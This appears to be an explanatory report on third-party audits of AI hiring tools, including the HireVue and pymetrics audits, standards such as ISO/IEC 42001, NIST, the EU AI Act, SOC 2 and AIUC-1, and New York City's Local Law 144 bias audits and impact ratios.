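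The researchers conclude that an assessment may be most valuable at the start, before a company has spent much on a bad idea. That is plausible, but in both tests they assessed work already done. They also relied on interviews and collected no data, performance records or documentation, so they have barely tested the part of the process that grades outcomes. PwC, which sells AI audits, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the research.

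### What auditors report from practice

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. When asked about comparable frameworks, most could name only companies' internal ones or products that support internal review. One, a lawyer at a large car maker, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams often know the business and the system better. Three experts expected errors, for example because assessors differ in skill and judgement. Two wanted the assessor to keep working with the company until it improved. This may help the company, but the assessor would later be grading the results of its own advice. The researchers found the experts largely through their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are.

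In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), auditors described audits that never began. Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, said she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem that the company couldn't fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability". Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of the audit firm Parity, had turned down companies that demanded to review her audits before publication. Nondisclosure agreements covered almost all audit reports, so auditors could not learn from one another's work.

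Unlike accountants, AI auditors don't share a common training. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) draws on interviews with 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools, whose backgrounds included engineering, law, journalism, advocacy and policy. Two 2020 audits of hiring software show how much the work can differ.

### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and online games. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software ranked the applicants, the top group went on to an interview, the bottom group was rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue builds for particular employers. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case, and it warned that this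 one was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

ORCAA describes its method as an extended conversation. It read HireVue's documentation and asked people how the software could fail them. Those it asked included HireVue staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns and planned how to address them.

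One concern was that the software sent video answers for human review at different rates for different ethnic groups. HireVue found that very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause, and that minority applicants gave more of them. It began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in referrals. That does not by itself show the new scores were fair. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of which remedies it had carried out.

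The audit included no analysis of the training data or code, according to VentureBeat. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not limited ORCAA's access. ORCAA looked at whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers would have given, but it considered validity only as it related to fairness. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that HireVue hired a second firm to do a psychological audit for a broader check.

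ORCAA's main finding was that "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones, "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In its press release, HireVue (2021) changed the opening words to "[HireVue] assessments", which made a finding about one product read like a finding about all of HireVue's products. HireVue did mention early-career applicants in the next sentence, but called the case "representative", the word ORCAA had warned against.

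Alex Engler concluded in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied a similar charge. Zuloaga said that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case, and that this case overlapped substantially with the assessments most applicants took. ORCAA's report does not support the press release, though she may be right about the overlap. Readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the report, and O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

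Companies still overstate audit results in this way. A single sentence in a note accompanying BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for a soft-skills test goes from compliance with audit requirements to the claim that "our tools are fair and unbiased".

### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

pymetrics screens applicants by how they play a set of online games. It trains a separate model for each job, using the games of an employer's successful staff. Before releasing a model, it tests for bias with the four-fifths rule, the 0.8 threshold in US employment guidelines. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021, report an audit of this process by four Northeastern University researchers. They asked five questions:

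- **Did the code apply the rule correctly?** They read it and found that it did, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
- **Did the models use sex or race as inputs?** They did not.
- **Could an employer trick the system into releasing a biased model?** The auditors tried, using manipulated training data. The software either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model that passed.
- **Could a member of staff release one?** Nothing in the software prevented it. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
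- **Did the preparation of the data distort the test?** Some groups had more missing game results than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with median values. The auditors tried other methods, and the model still passed at all but the strictest cut-offs.

The auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to its stated limits. Engler judged this audit much more thorough than ORCAA's but noted that it gave no bias statistics for finished models.

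The auditors made an unusual amount of the arrangement public. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page links to the contract, the budget, the auditors' report and an agreement by the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, not to work for pymetrics' competitors. According to Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, the $104,465 fee went to the university, not to the auditors personally. The last of three instalments was due within 30 days of the project's end, and the final report was due within 60 days. Wilson and colleagues say that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings.

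pymetrics could read the text 30 days before publication, ask the university to remove trade secrets, and have its repairs mentioned. It could not otherwise edit the text or stop publication. The version of Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the public can read lacks one section, on how pymetrics trains its models, which the auditors removed at the company's request.

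The company still had some influence. The auditors kept their test methods secret, but the work plan in the contract had already mentioned experiments with artificial training data, such as a sample of only white men. pymetrics itself drew the random sample of recent projects for the auditors to inspect. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although they did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

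### What the clean report covered

The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how pymetrics checked its models once employers were using them.

That last exclusion mattered. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics' models had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% failed it by a statistically significant margin, even after correction for the large number of tests. Those positions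 received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Only 40% of applicants in the records had stated their race, so the true figures could differ. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

These results do not show that Wilson and colleagues, the Northeastern auditors, made a mistake. They had checked that pymetrics tested each model before release on a reference group of people who had played the games earlier. The people who apply for a given job may differ from that group. The auditors had warned of this and were partly reassured by pymetrics' checks on models in use, which they had not audited. Their report gave an employer good evidence that pymetrics ran the test it described, but no evidence about selection rates among the employer's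 own applicants.

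## The standards AI products are audited against

The Northeastern auditors could check pymetrics against a numerical threshold because US employment guidelines already contained the four-fifths rule. Few other aspects of an AI product have such a rule. An auditor examining a vendor's risk management, security or data handling usually starts from a published standard. Most of these standards specify what a company should do, but not how well its product must perform.

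### When a criterion is fit for an audit

The IAASB's five characteristics of suitable criteria apply to published standards and to rules that a vendor has drafted for itself. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool proposes this criterion: "Average scores for men and women do not differ significantly." An auditor could object to it on all five grounds:

- **Relevance.** Criteria should produce information that helps readers decide. Employers interview people who score above a pass mark, so averages say little about who gets an interview.
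- **Completeness.** The averages leave out applicants who gave up because the video interview did not work with their screen reader.
- **Reliability.** "Significantly" could refer to a statistical test or to the size of the gap, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.
- **Neutrality.** The vendor could pick the months with the best figures.
- **Understandability.** A recruiter may take the sentence to mean that the tool treats men and women equally.

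A better version would be "In each job group, women's selection rate from January to June was at least 0.8 times men's, counting everyone who started an application." This still omits race and disability. The IAASB allows an audit of a single aspect when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the auditor may then need to make clear in the report that it does not cover the whole subject.

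The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they meet the readers' needs and come from either a law or a recognised expert body that developed them through an open process. It makes no such presumption about criteria written for one engagement, which are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. Ideally, the readers or the client acknowledge in advance that these criteria suit the readers' purposes. Readers must also be able to see the criteria. An auditor who discovers during the audit that the criteria are unsuitable has to consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if the work continues.

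### Process and outcome

A process criterion concerns what the company does, such as "a risk assessment exists", while an outcome criterion concerns the result, such as "the tool's rejection rates for qualified male and female applicants differ by less than five percentage points".

The auditor checks the process criterion by asking for the document. The outcome criterion takes much more work to check, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. The auditor might ask trained recruiters to assess a sample of applicants without seeing the tool's scores. If the tool rejected 12% of the men and 19% of the women whom the recruiters considered qualified, the seven-point gap would be a finding, though the vendor could argue that the recruiters were wrong.

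Process criteria also vary in strength. If a criterion requires only that a risk assessment exist, a single page written just before the audit satisfies it. A stronger criterion would require the vendor to finish the assessment before release, cover every legally protected group, and show what it changed as a result. Even then, a careful company can produce a biased tool. Outcome tests have limits too, because a careless company can pass one by luck and may not notice when the next version fails.

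According to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, the vendor has no comprehensive framework to follow, so it first considers which risks it wants to guard against, and its answer helps determine what the auditor measures. The audit may therefore miss a risk that the vendor has overlooked.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to control its AI work. The auditable requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*. They require the company to decide which activities the system covers, assign responsibilities, assess risks, train staff, control how they develop and use AI, check the results and correct failures.

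An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Internal Audit Guide for 2026*. A company uses its risk assessment to choose the controls it needs and records them in a "statement of applicability", so two certified companies may operate different controls. Auditors find much of their evidence in impact assessments, records of staff competence, event logs, internal audit reports and other documents that Standards Australia's *Spotlight on ISO/IEC 42001* lists as typical.

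ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to audit itself at planned intervals. According to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, this internal audit checks whether the management system meets the standard's requirements and the company's own, and whether it works in practice. At the hiring vendor, an internal auditor might take ten releases of the tool, check that each has an impact assessment dated before the release, and ask the engineers what they changed because of it. This requirement is looser than the internal audit function Schuett proposes, because the standard does not require the auditor to report to the board.

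Senior managers must then review the audit results, the monitoring data and any unresolved problems, and decide what to change. The minutes are good evidence of a management review if they name a decision, the person responsible and a deadline, but weak evidence if they record only "report noted", even if the managers met on time.

A company can follow the standard without seeking a certificate, and the standard's own text does not cover certification. Companies that want a certificate hire a certification body, which has to follow separate rules such as ISO/IEC 42006. Certification normally runs in a three-year cycle:

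1. The certifier reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready.
2. It interviews staff and inspects records to see whether they follow the documented system. The company must deal with any major failure before it receives the certificate.
3. It returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit.
4. It carries out a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

At each visit the certifier looks at a sample of the vendor's releases. If the vendor has made forty, the certificate may be based on a close look at five.

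### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for companies to use voluntarily. It has four functions: "govern" (set responsibilities and policies), "map" (understand the product's setting and risks), "measure" (test and track those risks) and "manage" (decide which to deal with and how). Each function has a list of desired results, one of which is that regular assessments involve independent assessors or staff who were not front-line developers of the system.

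NIST issues no certificates for its framework and warns against treating it as a checklist. An auditor can still use the framework, but has to add detail first. For instance, it calls for companies to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A vendor that found a large gap between its product's results for men and women would meet this provision by recording the gap. Other parts of the framework call for the vendor to respond to the risk, but none sets a maximum gap.

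The framework's content is also politically contested. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. An employer that wants its vendor to follow the framework should therefore name a version in the contract.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Before selling such software in the EU, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the software meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

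Providers of hiring software assess their own products. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares the product's technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the product before its release, so the CE mark on a hiring tool reflects an internal review. Authorities can later demand the documents and penalise the provider.

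Some other products need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, must use one unless they have fully applied the relevant European standards. An AI safety component in a medical device goes through the medical device procedure, which often involves a notified body. Under the Act's own procedure, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate.

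The duties for hiring software were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws is 2 August 2028. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk product has to repeat the assessment.

A European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, listed in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, appeared in 2026. Certification to the standard covers a company's management system and does not replace the assessment of the product, though buyers could easily mistake it for a route to compliance. Under the EU AI Act, a company gains a legal presumption of compliance only by following harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements those standards cover.

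### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

SOC 2 is an older standard that many software buyers already ask for. A licensed accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and the company chooses which of the others to include. At the hiring vendor, a SOC 2 auditor might check who can change the scoring model, but would not examine which candidates it recommends.

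*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports on a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria that adds material on AI, including model monitoring, the poisoning of training data and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. The AI additions are "points of focus", which help an auditor apply a criterion. Under the current criteria, a company does not have to address every point of focus.

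AIUC-1 covers the product's behaviour in more depth. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote it for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails. The company launched publicly in July 2025, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consultancy service, counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls under these requirements.

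Some of the controls concern process. For example, companies must have a written plan for harmful outputs that names the people responsible, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. They must also bring in outside experts at least every three months to test whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or opens restricted information. Auditors review the operational controls once a year.

Certified companies often publicise how many tests their products underwent. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for its aIQ Capture platform, while ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports 5,835 for the company's voice agents. Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* reports more than 3,000, with "zero critical failures". A buyer cannot use these figures to rank the three products without knowing how hard the tests were, which failures counted as critical and how many lesser failures there were.

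AIUC also accredits the auditors who apply its standard, whereas ISO leaves the accreditation of certifiers to other bodies. A vendor chooses which agent to submit for certification. If the hiring vendor sold both a scoring model and an agent that arranges interviews, it could have only the agent certified.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they called the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks the company's controls, with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the agent every quarter. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

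Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing "a promising step" but argues that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance. The tests are also quarterly, so if the vendor changes its agent a week after one, employers may use the new version for almost three months before an outsider tests it.

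### ForHumanity and IEEE

ForHumanity, a non-profit that campaigns for mandatory AI audits, writes audit criteria that allow only two findings, compliant or non-compliant. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* lets the audited company define what the audit covers in its contract with the certifier, but not in a way that is likely to mislead the public. Companies must often hold several certificates at once, so that a product cannot pass on AI law while failing on data protection.

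ForHumanity adapts its criteria to the law and shared morals of each country. It supports gender equality but, according to the manual, will leave that principle out of the criteria for a country that does not hold it. A hiring tool could therefore be certified in one country despite a bias that would make it fail in another.

The engineers' association IEEE runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, with criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE also publishes separate technical standards. One of these, IEEE 7001, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each group of people who need to understand a system, such as users or accident investigators. An auditor can check which level a product reaches.

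### One requirement from each standard

The table gives one requirement from each standard, in simplified wording, and evidence that an auditor of the hiring tool might accept. The AIUC-1 requirement follows the version LatticeFlow AI published.

| Standard | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess how the AI system could affect individuals, groups and society | A dated impact assessment that discusses career breaks and disability, with records of what the product team did about them |
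| NIST framework | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | The test plan, the results for each group, and the data and code needed to repeat the calculation |
| EU AI Act | State the product's accuracy, and how the provider measured it, in the instructions for use | The instructions that employers receive, and test records that support the figures |
| SOC 2 | Test and approve changes before putting them into use | For a sample of model updates, test results and an approval that predate the release |
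| AIUC-1 | Have qualified outsiders test for harmful outputs, including bias, at least every three months | A year of test reports that identify the testers and the version they tested |
| ForHumanity (UK data protection scheme) | Document that a supplier's AI component has its own certificate | A certificate for the language model that the vendor licenses, under the correct scheme |
| IEEE 7001 (level 3 for users) | Let users request a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done | A demonstration in which a recruiter asks about a score, checked against the inputs the model used |

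The ForHumanity requirement would deal with the problem Brundage and colleagues raise about products built on somebody else's model, but the hiring vendor could meet the requirement only if the larger developer agreed to seek a certificate.

None of the seven requirements limits the gap between groups, though New York City's law on hiring tools does prescribe how to calculate the gap. Elsewhere, the auditor often has to look for a limit in the vendor's own policies.

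### The developer's own principles

Many developers publish principles for their AI products. In the internal audit framework proposed by Raji and colleagues, auditors take their criteria from these principles, and an outside auditor can do the same. This has some merit, because customers may have relied on the company's promises, which can be stricter than the law or cover matters that no standard addresses. A promise has to be specific enough for an auditor to determine whether the company kept it, such as a commitment to withhold any release in which the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is below 0.8.

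The weakness of auditing a product against the company's own policy is that the company decides how hard the test will be. Suppose one vendor promises that women's selection rate will be at least 0.9 times men's and achieves 0.87, while a competitor promises 0.7 and achieves 0.72. The auditor fails the first vendor and passes the second, although the first has the smaller gap. This gives vendors a reason to promise less. A company can also omit its most serious risk from the policy, or relax the policy shortly before the audit.

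A clean report against such rules shows only that the company kept its own commitments, which is why G42's audits scored low in the study of safety frameworks. Certificates partly share this problem, because ISO/IEC 42001 has the company choose its own objectives and many of its controls.

An auditor can reduce the weakness by recording which version of the policy applies before seeing any results, and by telling readers how the policy compares with the law and outside standards. If the policy is so lenient that a pass would mislead employers, it is unsuitable under the IAASB's rules, and the auditor should refuse to use it.

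### A certified company with a biased product

Suppose the hiring vendor holds a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its impact assessment identifies sex bias as a serious risk, and its policy requires women's selection rate to be at least 0.8 times men's across all applicants. Each month an analyst calculates the ratio. The internal auditor checks the analyst's work, and senior managers review the results. These are the figures for one month:

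| Jobs | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 160 of 400 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Warehouse | 180 of 600 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.60 |
| All | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 356 of 1,000 (35.6%) | 1.05 |

The overall ratio looks excellent because most of the women applied for office jobs, where the tool selects a larger share of all applicants. For warehouse jobs, it selects women at little more than half the rate of men. The vendor has followed its policy every month, and its records are accurate.

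A good certifier might ask why the vendor combines different jobs, and could treat this as a flaw in the risk assessment. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a measure of fairness, and the certifier may have spent its few days at the company on other records. It can properly issue the certificate even though women who applied to the warehouse were at a disadvantage, because it is certifying that the vendor has a working system for managing AI risks.

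If an employer then notices the gap and complains, the standard requires the vendor to respond to the failure, look for its cause and check that the fix worked. If the vendor ignores the complaint, the certifier can raise this at the next surveillance audit and may eventually withdraw the certificate. If the vendor responds properly, it may keep the certificate throughout, including for the months in which women lost interviews. The certificate therefore gives the employer some reason to expect a proper response to complaints, but it is not evidence that the tool is currently free of bias.

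Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it obtained AIUC-1. It said, while advertising the new certificate, that governance alone does not answer every question a customer has. Harvey was promoting itself, but the hiring example supports the point. Even AIUC-1's quarterly bias tests might miss the warehouse problem if testers judged the tool's outputs one at a time, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of applicants.

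In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself recommends that institutions reach and document a conclusion about each high-risk deployment and update it when appropriate. For the employer, this would mean looking at selection rates for its own warehouse jobs.

### Checklists and judgement

One response to the warehouse case is to add "calculate the ratio separately for each job" to the checklist. This fits ForHumanity's approach, because each new rule has a clear answer and auditors can apply it the same way everywhere.

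Critics of checklists think that ethical judgement cannot be reduced to yes-or-no items. Suppose that long career breaks do predict which employees will leave within a year, but that the tool penalises mothers if it uses them. Whether it should use them depends on how much weight the employer's interest should have against the mothers'. A checklist can confirm that somebody considered this question, but not that they answered it correctly. It also covers only the harms its writers thought of, and staff may learn to satisfy it without thinking about the product, as Krieger said had happened with some self-assessments at Meta.

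An auditor who doesn't state criteria can't be held accountable. If the auditor fails a tool for being "unfair", the vendor cannot tell which rule it broke. If the auditor passes the tool, an applicant it rejected cannot show that the conclusion was wrong. A client who pays the auditor will also find it easier to dispute an impression than a number. Even the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) leaves auditors to judge how much each of its five characteristics of suitable criteria matters in a particular engagement.

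The reply is persuasive about the auditor's conclusion, because others need to be able to check it. But the critics are right that somebody has to make the ethical choice before anyone can write a checklist. For career breaks, the criteria could require the vendor to consult applicants who have taken them, write down the arguments for and against using that information, and name the person who decided. An auditor can check whether the vendor did all three. An auditor who disagrees with the decision can say so in a separate part of the report, where readers will recognise it as the auditor's opinion.

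## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City has set by law some of the choices that a vendor or auditor would otherwise make. Employers that rely on software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor calculate each year how the software's results differ by sex and race, and must publish the figures. The City Council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

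### Which tools the law covers

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software does this in three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or label alone.
- The employer uses several criteria but gives the tool's output more weight than any other.
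- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, which may include a person's decision.

The definition excludes software that only transcribes video interviews. It can cover a tool that decides which applicants get an interview, even if a manager later chooses whom to hire.

Much therefore depends on how an employer describes its own hiring. Two employers could license the same scoring tool, and one would need an audit because it interviews everybody above a pass mark and nobody else. The other would not need one if it tells its recruiters to give the score the same weight as experience and education. If its busy recruiters simply follow the score, the law probably applies there too, but nobody outside the company would know.

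### Duties and penalties

The law applies to employers and employment agencies but not to the vendors that build most of the tools. Wright and colleagues explain that this is because the city has power over employers within its boundaries but not over software companies based elsewhere. An employer can still ask its vendor for an audit, and the vendor can give the auditor applicant records from several customers. The employer may rely on this pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. An auditor may use test data only when there are too few real applicant records for a statistically significant result.

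The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor as an employee, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule doesn't mention the audit fee, which the company under audit usually pays.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

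Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. According to Wright and colleagues, the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. They put the maximum at $547,500 a year, based on one $1,500 violation every day. They also note that the law doesn't give applicants the right to sue over a missing audit.

The duties were still the same in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A newer measure, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how hiring tools affect the city's own employees. It uses Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool but does not change the audit duty.

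### How the auditor calculates an impact ratio

The **selection rate** is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer moves forward after using the tool. The **impact ratio** is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 400 men and 300 women apply and the employer moves forward 200 of the men and 120 of the women, the results are:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
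|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.80 |

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and again for combinations of sex and race, such as Asian men or Black women. Results for the combined groups can show a problem that doesn't appear in the broader ones, but some of the combined groups are very small. Say that ten of the 300 women are Native American and four of them advance. If the highest rate among the combined groups is also 50%, their impact ratio is 0.80, the same as for women as a whole. If only three advanced, it would be 0.60, and if five did, it would be 1.00. One fewer success among all 300 women would lower their ratio only from 0.80 to 0.79.

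The department's own sample calculation has the same weakness. It includes four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the men and two of the women do well on the tool, so a difference of one person produces ratios of 1.00 and 0.67.

The rule lets the auditor omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ten Native American women are 1.4% of the 700 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The summary would still have to justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate. A reader could use these to work out the ratio.

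The 2% limit is a poor guide to which results are reliable because it depends on a group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. The sample calculation has only 168 applicants, so a group of four makes up 2.4% and the auditor has to include its ratio. In pooled records of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a stable result.

Some tools only score applicants and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the **scoring rate**, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. If 220 of the 400 men and 130 of the 300 women score above the median, their scoring rates are 55% and 43%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.79. But suppose the employer interviews only the top 70 applicants, 56 men and 14 women. Women are then interviewed at a third of the men's rate. The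 scoring rate doesn't reflect this gap because it counts everyone above the median alike.

Pooling data can also hide differences between jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics' models passed the four-fifths rule overall but failed it for about a tenth of positions. They point out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between overall results and results for each position. The guidance's worked example appears to merge records from different jobs and even different employers. An auditor who followed it would report a single acceptable ratio for the vendor whose tool favoured men for warehouse work.

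### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies with the law if it publishes that result and gives the required notice.

The calculation comes from the US employment guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. The ratio for women in the first example barely meets that threshold. The rule is a rough guide, and neither a ratio of 0.79 nor one of 0.81 settles whether an employer has broken the law. New York adopted the calculation but not the threshold, and other laws determine whether an employer has discriminated.

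An employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 complies with city law but gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. It could also draw the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates job discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider a city fine the smaller risk. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish bad results.

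The federal risk may have shrunk since they wrote. The Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against "disparate impact", which covers practices that put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began to apply existing civil rights law to hiring technology, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that without safeguards, AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain.

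### What the ratios leave out

Burrows writes that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check this. A tool that scored applicants at random would select about the same share of every large group, so its impact ratios would be close to 1, even though it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants.

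The required calculations also leave out age and disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such software could have excellent ratios in a New York audit if it treated men and women of every race alike, and so could a tool that marks down people who speak slowly because of a disability.

Even for sex and race, the rules leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list the reliability of the data and the range of groups among the points other cities should improve on. They work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits.

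### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for the required documents as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report, 13 had published a notice to applicants, and only 11 had published both. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, of which 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

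The students found no report for about 95% of employers, but the study does not show how many of these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law does not cover. It might have sent its notices by email, put its report on a page that the students missed, or commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

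Employers' replies show how much the law's application depends on their own judgement. Of the 26 that responded, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Another employer had published an audit and argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The search also took place only four months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

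The published audits were of limited use to applicants. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit report, and often found neither. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the figures could not compare the tool with the human recruiters who might replace it, because employers don't have to publish ratios for recruiters.

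### Why almost every published ratio looks good

The 18 employers had published 13 different reports between them, because some used the same vendor's audit. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors had left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios were for indigenous people.

Auditors have given reasons to doubt that the tools are really that even-handed. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). According to Wright and colleagues, auditors said in those interviews that many hiring tools on the market, possibly most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

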